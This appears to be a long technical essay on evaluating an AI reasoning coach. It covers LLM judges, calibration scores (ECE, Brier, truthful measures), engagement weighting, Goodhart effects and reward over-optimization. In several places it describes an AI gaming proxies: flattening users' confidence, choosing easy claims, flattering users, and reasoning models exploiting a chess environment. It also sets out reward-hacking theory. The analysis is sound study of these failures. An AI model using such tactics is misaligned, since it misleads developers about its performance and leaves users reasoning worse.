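An LLM judge can grade every conversation soon after it ends, and its rubric can reward things that users don't, such as raising an awkward counterargument. But researchers usually check judges by how well they agree with people, so judges can have the same problems as ratings. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* that research on dialogue has in effect defined quality as agreement with human preferences. If people prefer sycophantic advice, a judge that matches their preferences perfectly will favour it too. Sharma and colleagues found a case of this in a preference model, a reward model that predicts which of two responses is better. It sometimes preferred the response with more disempowerment potential, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless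 responses.

A better check compares the judge's marks with the outcome the developers care about. Chen and colleagues did this for sales conversations on a Chinese matchmaking platform, where consultants sell a service to parents looking for a partner for an adult child. They sampled 60 conversations between parents and human consultants, 25 of which had ended in a payment. A language model marked each conversation from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. The overall mark had a rank correlation of 0.272 with payment, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

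The individual qualities varied widely in how strongly they correlated with payment. The correlation was 0.368 for how fully the consultant drew out the parents' needs, 0.354 for how well the consultant paced the conversation, and only 0.018 for how well the consultant remembered earlier details. An overall score that includes memory therefore gives credit for something with no visible bearing on payment. When the researchers gave more weight to pacing and none to memory, the overall score's correlation with payment rose to 0.351, but they chose those weights using the same 60 conversations, so some of the improvement is probably luck.

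The study covers only 60 conversations, and selling a matchmaking service has little to do with reasoning, so the study is useful mainly for its method, which is PARADISE with a verified outcome in place of satisfaction. The coach's developers could have a judge score conversations on several qualities and see which scores predict users' results on a delayed, unassisted test. They would need roughly a hundred users to take the test to reliably detect a correlation of about 0.27, and a second group to confirm the weights. They should also analyze different kinds of conversation separately. In a pilot that mixed 14 human and AI conversations, Chen and colleagues found that higher scores went with worse outcomes, largely because the two kinds were mixed.

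Automatic judges can also pass failed attempts that look successful. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as customer service or online shopping. An agent might greet the customer, explain its plan and confirm a booking that never reached the database. In a customer-service benchmark, a program can check the database to determine which attempts failed. A judge with a generic rubric passed 17.3% of the failures. The researchers had a language model repeatedly revise the rubric against attempts with known outcomes, which lowered that rate to 11.5%.

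The improvement came from just three attempts, and overall the new rubric did not agree with the true outcomes significantly more often. The judge was also a small model by 2026 standards, and a stronger one would probably catch more of these failures. But the researchers are right to report false passes separately, because a false pass can lead a team to release a system that doesn't work, while a false fail usually leads only to a retry.

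Judging the coach's conversations is harder, because no database records whether the user worked out a careful estimate alone. The judge can look for signs, such as whether the user mentioned past delays before the coach did. Only testing users without the coach can show whether those signs are reliable. The developers would have to repeat that test after tuning, since an assistant can learn to produce whatever a rubric rewards.

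### Cheap ways to raise each score

The table gives, for each proxy, the cheapest way to raise it on the coach without helping the user.

| Proxy | What it tracks | Cheapest way to raise it without helping the user |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent or number of turns | Exposure, along with confusion and idle time | Split one question into four |
| Completion | Whether the user reached the end | Suggest an answer wherever users tend to get stuck |
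| Return visits | Whether the user wants something again | Give verdicts without showing how to reach them |
| Words written | Effort, along with talkativeness and the means of input | Add a microphone button |
| Ratings of quality or enjoyment | Courtesy and clarity, along with agreement | Tell users they are right |
| Self-reported learning | The feeling of having learned | End with a list of things the user has "mastered" |
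| Ratings of trust | How reliable the assistant seems | Make it chattier |
| LLM judge's marks | Features of the transcript that the rubric names | Have the coach write the counterargument and ask the user to agree |
| Calibration score | The match between stated confidence and outcomes | Steer users towards claims that are easy to judge |

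## Calibration scores and the ways to game them

Calibration looks like the safest of these proxies because the score depends on facts. The coach's developers record each claim, the confidence assigned to it, and whether it turned out true. They also have to choose a scoring formula, and the two most common formulas can rank the same users in opposite orders.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

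To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), developers sort claims into groups by stated confidence, for instance 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. For each group they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of claims that were true. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

ECE = sum over groups of (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |average confidence − share true|

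The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no groups. It counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower scores are better on both measures. If the tram enthusiast gives a 65% chance that the line will open on time and it does, the claim scores (0.65 − 1)², or about 0.12. If the line opens late, the claim scores 0.65², or about 0.42.

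Suppose users bring the coach 100 claims. Fifty are each true with probability 0.9 and fifty with probability 0.1. Users who know each claim's probability and report it have an expected ECE near 0 and an expected Brier score of 0.09. If they instead answer 50% every time, their expected ECE is also near 0, because about half of the claims are true. But their answers no longer distinguish likely claims from unlikely ones, and their expected Brier score is worse, at 0.25.

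If developers tune the coach on ECE, it can therefore score well by flattening its users' confidence. It can pair each claim that users rate at 90% with one they rate at 10%, and persuade them to say 50% for both. ECE then stays near 0, or falls if some of those users were overconfident to begin with, but the users' estimates become less useful. Nudging every estimate a little towards the middle wouldn't work, because users who said 70% about claims that are true 90% of the time would be off by 20 points, which would raise ECE.

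The Brier score catches this because it measures more than calibration. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits Allan Murphy with splitting it, in 1973, into three parts:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration term (often called "reliability", although a lower value is better) is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share of claims that are true in each group. Resolution is the average squared gap between the share true in each group and the share true overall, so it is high when users separate likely claims from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the claims and is the overall share true times the share false, which here is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

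The table adds a third way of answering, in which users round their confidence to 100% or 0%. The calibration term and resolution are long-run values, and the ECE is the average over many samples of 100 claims.

| Users' reports | Expected ECE | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% (honest) | 0.033 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 50% throughout | 0.024 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
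| 100% and 0% (overconfident) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The overconfident users score worst of the three groups on ECE but nearly as well as the honest users on the Brier score. Most people who had to act on these estimates would prefer the overconfident ones to a column of 50s. A forecast is useful in Murphy's terms if its resolution exceeds its calibration term, because it then scores better than always giving the overall share of claims that are true. The overconfident users' estimates easily meet this standard, while the flat ones don't.

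*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) also gives an older two-part decomposition of the Brier score, which adds the calibration term to the average variance of outcomes within each group. For the honest users, that variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is their whole Brier score. They could lower it only by finding out more about the claims. Developers who use ECE should at least report resolution next to it, because a fall in both suggests that the coach is pushing its users to state similar confidence in every claim.

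### Why an honest user can score worse

The table also shows that the flat report has a slightly lower expected ECE than the honest one. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) defines a calibration measure as truthful if forecasters get their lowest expected error by reporting the true probabilities whenever they know them. ECE fails this test, as does every other established calibration measure the paper examined, apart from scores like Brier's.

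Honest users can, by chance, get a worse calibration score than users who say 50% every time. Suppose that 43 of the 50 claims the honest users put at 90% turn out true, along with 7 of the 50 they put at 10%. Both groups are 4 points off, so the honest users have an ECE of 0.04. Users who said 50% throughout have a single group, where the shortfall in the first 50 claims cancels the excess in the other 50. Exactly 50 of their 100 claims are true, so their ECE is 0. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that if a forecaster replaces every report with the average of all her reports, her error on the calibration measures known at the time never goes up, whatever the outcomes.

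The effect is largest when people give precise answers. In an example that Hartline and colleagues use, the true probabilities are spread between one third and two thirds, and an honest forecaster reports each one exactly. No two reports are the same, so if claims are grouped by the exact probability reported, each group holds one claim, and the share of true claims in it is either 0% or 100%. The gap between that share and the reported probability is then at least 33 points in every group. A forecaster who said 50% for each of 100 such claims would typically have a gap of only about 4 points.

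Wider groups reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) show that the honest forecaster's chance error grows with the square root of the number of groups. With ten groups, it is roughly three times that of someone who puts every claim in one group. They also compared versions of an image classifier using the usual error measure, and the ranking trend reversed when they went from 5 groups to 2,000. A team that chooses the number of groups after seeing the results can therefore choose which version wins, so it should fix the number beforehand.

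Hartline and colleagues then construct a measure that is perfectly truthful, the averaged two-bin calibration error. It works as follows:

1. Pick a threshold at random between 0 and 1, and split the claims into those with a confidence below it and the rest.
2. In each part, add up confidence minus outcome over all the claims, and square the total.
3. Add the two squares and divide by the square of the number of claims.
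4. Average the result over all possible thresholds.

Honesty is optimal because of how misreports and luck contribute to the score. In any group of claims, the total of confidence minus outcome can differ from zero because the reports differ from the true probabilities and because luck moves the outcomes. On average, the squared total equals the square of the summed misreports plus an amount for luck, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for each claim with true probability *p*. The luck part adds up to the same sum however the claims are grouped, and honest reports bring the other part to zero. Ordinary ECE lacks this property because it adds up the absolute values of the groups' totals instead of their squares. If two equally large groups are each typically off by 3 claims through luck, merging them lowers ECE on average, because some of the luck cancels and the merged group is typically off by only about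 4 claims, not 6.

This measure removes the advantage of flattening but gives little reward for being informative. In the worked case, honest and flat users tie at 0.0009. If each claim is instead equally likely to be of either kind, so that the mix varies from sample to sample, honest users still get 0.0009 and flat users get 0.0025. Both figures shrink towards zero as the log grows, because a flat report at the right average is also well calibrated.

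### Repairing past errors

The proof for the two-bin measure assumes that all the reports are in before anyone sees an outcome. The coach's users may come back for months and see results as they go, which opens another way to game the score. Haghtalab and colleagues illustrate it with rounds of three events: a fair coin flip, then something certain not to happen, then something certain to happen. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. After thirty rounds, the share of heads will typically be about 7 percentage points from 50%, which raises her ECE.

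A strategic forecaster also says 50% for the coin. If it lands heads, she says 50% again for the event she knows won't happen. If it lands tails, she says 50% for the event she knows will. Every round now contains one hit and one miss at 50%, so she gets an ECE of exactly 0 by hiding what she knows.

Few users would deliberately understate their confidence to improve their calibration scores, but a coach with access to the log could learn to make them do it. Suppose only eight of the ten claims a user made at 90% confidence were correct. If the coach persuades her to put 90% on the next ten claims she is certain of, and all ten are correct, she will have 18 hits out of 20 and appear perfectly calibrated at 90%.

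Haghtalab and colleagues reduce the incentive by averaging the error over random subsets of the claims, so that a forecaster can't tell exactly which past errors to offset. Under their measure, honest forecasting is never worse than the best strategy by more than a constant factor. They left open whether a measure could make honesty exactly optimal.

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that no calibration measure can be perfectly truthful if it must also be complete and sound. A measure is complete if a calibrated forecaster's expected error tends to zero as claims accumulate, and sound if a miscalibrated forecaster's expected error does not.

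The simplest argument covers measures that ignore the order of the claims. A forecaster gives the probability of heads for each of *n* coin flips, then the probability of each of *n* events that are certain to happen. In the rare case that every flip comes up tails, an honest forecaster's record has *n* reports of 50% with no hits, followed by *n* correct reports of 100%, which looks badly miscalibrated. If she keeps saying 50% during the certain events, her record has *n* misses and *n* hits at 50%, which looks perfect. For large *n*, a complete and sound measure must give the second record a lower error. So a forecaster who is honest except in this rare case does better on average than one who is always honest.

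For measures that take order into account, Gokul and colleagues change a calibrated record into a miscalibrated one, one claim at a time. The expected error must rise at some step, and at that step a forecaster can gain by misreporting.

The practical damage is small. The gain this proof guarantees shrinks exponentially with the number of claims, and the same researchers construct complete and sound measures under which honesty is very nearly optimal. Developers can also avoid the sequential problem by collecting a batch of confidences before they reveal any outcome, but people who want to become better calibrated need to see how their earlier claims turned out.

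### Proper scoring rules and the choice of questions

A scoring rule is proper if people get their best expected score on each claim by stating the probability they believe. The Brier score is proper. If a claim is true with probability *p* and the user reports *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *q* = *p*. Saying 50% about a claim with a 90% chance of being true adds 0.4², or 0.16, to the expected score. Misreporting to offset past errors doesn't improve the score either, because each claim is scored separately. But the Brier score is not complete, meaning that a perfect forecaster doesn't score zero. It still gets 0.09 on average in the worked case and 0.25 on coin flips, so developers can't read a Brier score as a distance from perfect calibration.

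The other term, *p*(1 − *p*), is the minimum expected score, which no report can lower. It is 0.25 for a coin flip, 0.09 for a claim that is 90% likely to be true, and about 0.01 for one that is 99% likely. A proper scoring rule encourages honest answers to the questions asked, but whoever chooses those questions still determines the minimum.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove the extent of this problem on sites where volunteers forecast public events for points. A forecaster who wants to keep her average Brier score at or below 0.09 should skip every question with a probability between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly. If she correctly gives an event a 70% chance, for example, her expected score on that question is 0.21. Any forecast between 30% and 70% would raise her average whatever happens, since even the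 best possible score for a forecast of 60% is 0.16. She would therefore skip the uncertain questions, on which people most need help.

One remedy is to score people relative to others who answered the same question, which removes much of the advantage of choosing easy questions. Sempere and Lawsen show that adding up these relative scores creates another loophole. The average of everyone's forecasts always scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average, so anyone can gain points by copying it on every question. A coach tuned on such a score could simply show users the average estimate.

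Ranking users would also undo some of the protection. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) points out that a contest can create bad incentives even when it uses a proper scoring rule. If one person thinks an event is 80% likely, another thinks it is 90% likely, and both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which he thinks has a 20% chance. If he reports 95% instead, he wins if it does happen, which he thinks has an 80% chance. A leaderboard might keep the coach's users interested, but it would encourage them to exaggerate.

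### What a conversation adds

On a forecasting site, the forecaster at least produces the probability. In a conversation, the assistant helps choose the claim, time the answer and decide what the user reads first, so it can change an honest user's score even if nobody misreports anything.

The coach can start with easy claims. If it opens by asking for "something you could check this week", users will tend to bring claims that are nearly settled. Adding 100 claims at 99% to the 100 in the worked case lowers the honest users' Brier score from 0.09 to 0.05.

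The timing of the recorded confidence matters as much. In January, an informed person might give the tram line 65%. In late May, with the timetable published and test runs under way, anybody can say 97%. A coach that spreads its questions over several weeks, or saves only the last revision, will get better scores than one that asks once in January. Developers can prevent this by fixing a forecast date for each claim.

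The most direct way for a coach to game the score is to give users hints before they revise their answers. In the worked case, suppose users have no idea which claims are likely and would say 50% to all of them. If the coach tells them whether claims similar to each one usually come true, their Brier score could drop from 0.25 to 0.09 in one session. The improvement on those 100 claims is real, but it would take a delayed test without the coach to show whether users could find such information themselves.

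The coach can also change users' confidence by how it writes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people a language model's answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these judgements with the model's own confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers.

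One measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models' own confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78, while the confidence of people who read the standard explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by trusting the models too much.

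A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." The models are old now, but the finding is about readers, and there is little reason to think people have stopped taking length as a sign of knowledge.

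Those people were judging the model's claims, not their own, so the result applies to the coach only by analogy. If it does apply, the coach could change its users' confidence through the length of its messages, regardless of the evidence. It could then lower ECE by writing longer messages when users are underconfident on average and shorter ones when they are overconfident.

Steyvers and colleagues also narrowed the gap by keeping only the judgements in which the wording matched the model's confidence, so that people had read "I am not sure" when the model was unsure. In these judgements, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is a good reason for an ordinary assistant to word its answers that way. But on the multiple-choice questions, where people also gave their own answers, those answers were no more accurate. A reasoning coach could use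 the same technique to raise its users' calibration score while teaching them only to read its tone.

### The assistant's calibration and the user's

An assistant can be well calibrated about its own answers while its users are not, and the reverse is possible too. Developers have a good method for improving the assistant's side. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, begin from the usual way of training a model to reason, which gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a justified answer, and admitting ignorance earns no more than a confident error. They had the model state a confidence *q* with each answer, and subtracted its Brier score from the reward:

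reward = correct − (*q* − correct)², where "correct" is 1 or 0

If an answer is right with probability *p* and the model states confidence *q*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, which maximizes the first term, and by stating *p* as its confidence, which makes the second term zero.

The correctness term is essential because a model trained on the Brier score alone could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state a confidence of 0, and score perfectly. By choosing its answer, the model also chooses the claim it will be scored on, much as a forecaster can improve a score by choosing easy questions.

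Even with that term, some proper rules can be gamed. The logarithmic score, another common rule, sets a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the reward subtracts this penalty, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right gets a higher reward for giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues tested this in a toy task where a model saw up to five draws from five options and had to predict the next, but could also give an invalid answer. With the logarithmic score, the model learned to give an invalid answer almost every time, and ended with an ECE of 0 and an accuracy of 0. With the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. The model trained with the logarithmic score did not collapse on a realistic set of questions, however, so models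 don't always learn to exploit a loophole in the formula.

On those questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, ordinary training left a 7-billion-parameter model with an ECE of 0.37. Training with the Brier term lowered this to 0.03 and barely changed accuracy, which was 62.1% instead of 63.0%. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34. On six other sets of questions, training with the Brier term reduced ECE by less, from 0.46 to 0.21. That is a large improvement, but an error of 21 points is still too big for users to rely on the model's percentages.

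Better calibration would help the reasoning coach give better hints, since its confidence would better match its accuracy. But the coach's calibration doesn't measure users' reasoning, and users may simply copy its confidence figure. Developers can distinguish users' calibration from the coach's by recording each user's confidence before the coach comments on the claim, and storing the coach's estimate in a separate column. Users have probably learned something lasting if their initial confidence ratings become better calibrated from month to month on comparable new claims. If only the ratings they revise after the coach's hints improve, the coach may just be getting better at giving hints.

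### Linking calibration to engagement

A team that wants users to stay and to be well calibrated may be tempted to combine the two goals in one score, for instance by weighting each user's calibration by minutes spent or by scoring only those who finish. Any such combination is an "engagement-linked calibration score", but this is not a standard metric, so anyone who reports one has to give the formula.

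"Calibration" also has other meanings in work on dialogue systems. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), a framework for evaluating engagement, uses it to mean fitting a formula that predicts from offline test scores how a change will affect engagement in a live experiment. A system could be well calibrated in this sense even if its users held false beliefs.

*KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest published design to a calibration measure that accounts for when users leave. The paper uses "information calibration" to mean fitting what an assistant says to what the user already knows and can take in. A language model plays the user, and the system maps the concepts needed to answer a question and how they depend on each other. Each concept is in one of four states, from "unaware" to "knows well". A good explanation moves a concept up one state, unless the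 simulated user lacks the groundwork for it or has too much to absorb at once.

KnowSim computes three measures from these states. Knowledge gain adds up the steps by which concepts advanced. Delivery calibration combines the share of explained concepts that the user could absorb with the share of teachable concepts that the assistant conveyed. Cognitive overload compares the load in each turn with the user's capacity. The conversation ends when the simulated user has mastered the material or has stopped making progress for a while, or after 15 turns at most. A long session therefore doesn't raise the scores by itself, which is a sensible way to account for engagement.

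Lee and colleagues checked the KnowSim simulator against 705 sessions with real people. Where people's results clearly favoured one assistant or teaching strategy, KnowSim's results favoured the same one 73% of the time in mathematics and 74% on expert questions. It did best for novices, and no better than chance for intermediate users in mathematics. Delivery calibration, the measure nearest to the system's purpose, matched the human results least often. The simulated users also never forget anything within a session. They never state a confidence level that could be checked against an outcome, so an assistant could do well on all three measures and still leave its users badly overconfident.

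Combining engagement with calibration in the ordinary sense creates a problem that no scoring rule can fix. Suppose the coach has 100 users. Sixty have a Brier score of 0.10 and stay for 20 minutes, while forty have a score of 0.30 and stay for 5. The plain average is 0.18. Weighted by time, it is

(60 × 20 × 0.10 + 40 × 5 × 0.30) ÷ (60 × 20 + 40 × 5) = 180 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 0.129

If the forty then leave, the reported score, now averaged over the remaining users, falls from 0.18 to 0.10, though nobody reasons any better. This can happen even if every user is honest, so a proper scoring rule doesn't prevent it.

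Time weighting can also make the coach's score worse when the coach helps its users. For example, a new version might suit the forty weaker users, who would then stay for 20 minutes and improve from 0.30 to 0.25. The plain average would improve from 0.18 to 0.16, but the time-weighted average would worsen from 0.129 to 0.16, because the people who most needed the coach would now count for more. A team that tuned on the weighted score would reject this version and prefer one that drove those users away.

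Developers can avoid both errors by giving equal weight to everyone who started and by reporting engagement separately. When a user leaves before giving a final confidence, developers can use the opening one instead. If the forty who left had opening scores of 0.30, the average stays at 0.18. This assumes that people who quit gained nothing from the coach, which is cautious unless the coach made their judgement worse before they left.

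## What happens to a score when a system is tuned on it

Equal weighting and a proper scoring rule would improve the coach's score, but the score would still be an imperfect measure of how well users reason. When developers tune on an imperfect score, some kinds of error only make the gains look bigger than they are, while others make further tuning harmful.

### Four types of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways optimization can break the link between a proxy and a target: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Real cases often combine them.

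Selecting on a noisy score produces a regressional effect. Suppose the developers try thirty prompts for a week each and keep the one with the best score. That prompt is probably better than average, but luck probably also raised its score, perhaps because its users happened to bring easy claims that week. The score will therefore tend to overestimate the prompt's true benefit.

An extremal effect appears when tuning pushes a system beyond the range where anyone has observed the proxy and the target together. In the coach's early logs, for example, sessions might have had three to eight questions, with users who answered more of them reasoning better. If tuning raises the number to forty, users may type anything to finish. The developers may have fitted too simple a relationship to a narrow range, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low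 in winds above its design limit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal effects are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes sharply as a system is scaled up.

A causal Goodhart effect occurs when developers change something that is correlated with the target but doesn't cause it. For example, careful users may both open more sources and reason better. A coach that opens a source in every conversation will produce the same log entries without making anyone more careful.

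In an adversarial effect, someone with their own aims responds to the measure. If the coach awards a badge for every changed mind, some users will first claim a view they don't hold so that they can abandon it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

### Picking the best of 100 versions

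To calculate the regressional effect, suppose the developers have 100 versions of the coach. Their true benefits follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, in arbitrary units. Each version's score is its benefit plus a measurement error, which is independent of the benefit and follows the same bell curve.

The scores then have a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a score is real. When both averages are zero, it is:

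expected benefit = score × variance of benefit ÷ (variance of benefit + variance of error)

Both variances are 1, so the winner's expected benefit is half its score, or about 1.77.

A team that reported 3.55 would overstate the benefit by a factor of two. The selection was still worthwhile, because a version picked at random has an expected benefit of 0, though selecting with a perfect measure would have given 2.51. Testing 10,000 versions would raise the winning score to about 5.45 and its expected benefit to 2.72. As Gao and colleagues point out, if this were the only effect, the target (here, the benefit) would always rise with the proxy (the score).

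Developers can also correct for it. *Embedded Agency* recommends that they "just use Bayes", which here means halving every score. If some versions have noisier scores than others, the correction can change which version ranks first. Suppose one version scores 3.0 with an error variance of 1, and another, tested on four times as many users, scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25. Their expected benefits are 1.5 and 2.0, so the developers should choose the version with the lower score.

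Testing the winner again on new users would remove the part of the error that was due to luck, but not errors that recur in every test, such as those caused by users' liking for flattery.

### When tuning does harm

Suppose the coach has ten units of effort to spend in each conversation. It can spend them on challenge, *c*, such as asking for counter-evidence, or on flattery, *f*. Users' ratings reward both, and flattery more:

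proxy = *c* + 1.5*f*

target = *c* − 0.5*f*

Early versions of the coach waste much of the conversation and put four-fifths of the effort they do use into challenging the user. The developers improve the coach until it uses all ten units, then keep tuning it on ratings.

| Challenge | Flattery | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 11 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 13 | 1 |
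| 0 | 10 | 15 | −5 |

Up to (8, 2), the proxy and the target rise in exact proportion. After that, no unused effort remains, so the proxy can rise only by replacing challenge with flattery. Each unit replaced adds 0.5 to the proxy and takes 1.5 from the target. Moving from (8, 2) to (0, 10) raises the proxy from 11 to 15 and lowers the target from 7 to −5, which is worse than having no coach.

A team that compared the two measures during the early stage would have found a perfect correlation, and more data from that stage wouldn't have revealed the problem. Testing the final version on new users would confirm the score of 15, because users do like it. The numbers are invented, but Cheng and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to sycophantic responses that made them surer they were right.

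This example combines an extremal effect, in which the relationship between proxy and target changes when the effort runs out, with a causal one, in which flattery raises ratings without improving anyone's reasoning.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, investigate when a proxy can't fail in this way. They call a proxy and a target hackable if one possible behaviour does better than another on the proxy but worse on the target. The ratings above are hackable because (0, 10) does better than (8, 2) on the proxy but worse on the target. With an unhackable proxy, a change that raises the expected proxy can never lower the expected target.

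Their example is a robot that can clean any of three rooms, which its owner values equally. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms that scores higher on it is worse for the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Leaving something out of a proxy can therefore be harmless, but it is easy to leave out too much.

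Even the harmless case depends on the robot having a fixed list of options. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can also choose between behaviours at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every possible policy exactly as the target does, or if either measure gives every policy the same value.

To see why, suppose three versions of the coach have target values of 10, 6 and 0, and proxy values of 10, 2 and 0, so both measures rank them in the same order. A fourth coach that behaves like the best version in 40% of conversations and like the worst in the rest averages 4 on both measures. It scores higher than the middle version on the proxy (4 against 2) but lower on the target (4 against 6). Language models normally generate text partly at random, so training can produce mixtures like this.

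The theorem rules out a simplified proxy that is safe under any amount of training. It doesn't show that training will find the harmful behaviour, and Skalse and colleagues say hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts pairs of behaviours that tuning might never reach. They prove that any finite set of policies that differ in what they do has an unhackable proxy that tells some policies apart without ranking them all exactly as the target does. A crude score may therefore be good enough for choosing between five fixed prompts even if it would be dangerous to train on.

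*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition, which it credits to Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the target is hackable only if the policy that does best on the proxy is worse on the target than the policy the developers started from. The flattery example is still hackable, but the choice among 100 versions is not, on average, because the winner's expected benefit of 1.77 is above the starting point of 0. This definition is more useful to a developer, who mainly needs to know whether tuning will leave users worse off than before.

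### Over-optimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far a language model could be optimized before its real performance fell. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" standard, in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and then optimized a language model against those proxies. At each stage they could check the language model's gold score.

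They optimized in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* responses and the one with the highest proxy score wins. The other method was reinforcement learning. They measured how far each method had moved the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model behaves exactly as it did at the start and grows as it favours responses it would originally have given rarely. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score followed two curves:

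best-of-*n*: gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gain = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly it later bends down. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Reaching zero takes far more responses than reaching the peak, because the KL divergence for best-of-*n* is only log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Under the formula, a gain that peaked at 100 responses would disappear at about five million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

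Larger proxy models and more preference data raised gold scores and reduced over-optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n*, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

Gao and colleagues attribute part of the early shortfall to regressional effects and most of the later decline to extremal ones, as the proxies had to judge responses unlike those they were trained on. They expected no adversarial effects because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. Models are no longer so limited. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites evidence that reasoning models told to beat a chess engine often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win once they inferred that the engine was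 too strong.

The bigger limitation for a reasoning coach is that the gold standard is a model of people's preferences. The curves therefore measure the gap between a proxy and those preferences, but not the gap between what people prefer and what helps them. If users prefer flattery, a flattering coach could do well even on the gold score. Its developers could stop tuning before that score peaks and still make users' reasoning worse.

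Later work has found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline. But a decline does not always occur. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimized proxies in thousands of small simulated environments, such as grids that a program has to cross, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

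Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the role of data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of preference comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Once *K* passes roughly log *M*, moving further from the starting model brings no more gain and risks over-optimization. Extra data helps only slowly. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises log *M* from 8.0 to 12.6, which raises the achievable gain by only about 25%.

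### Rare but very large errors

Developers often limit a model's KL divergence from its starting point, hoping to keep it where the reward model is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Some policies then get an arbitrarily high proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to the original model and doing no better than it on the target.

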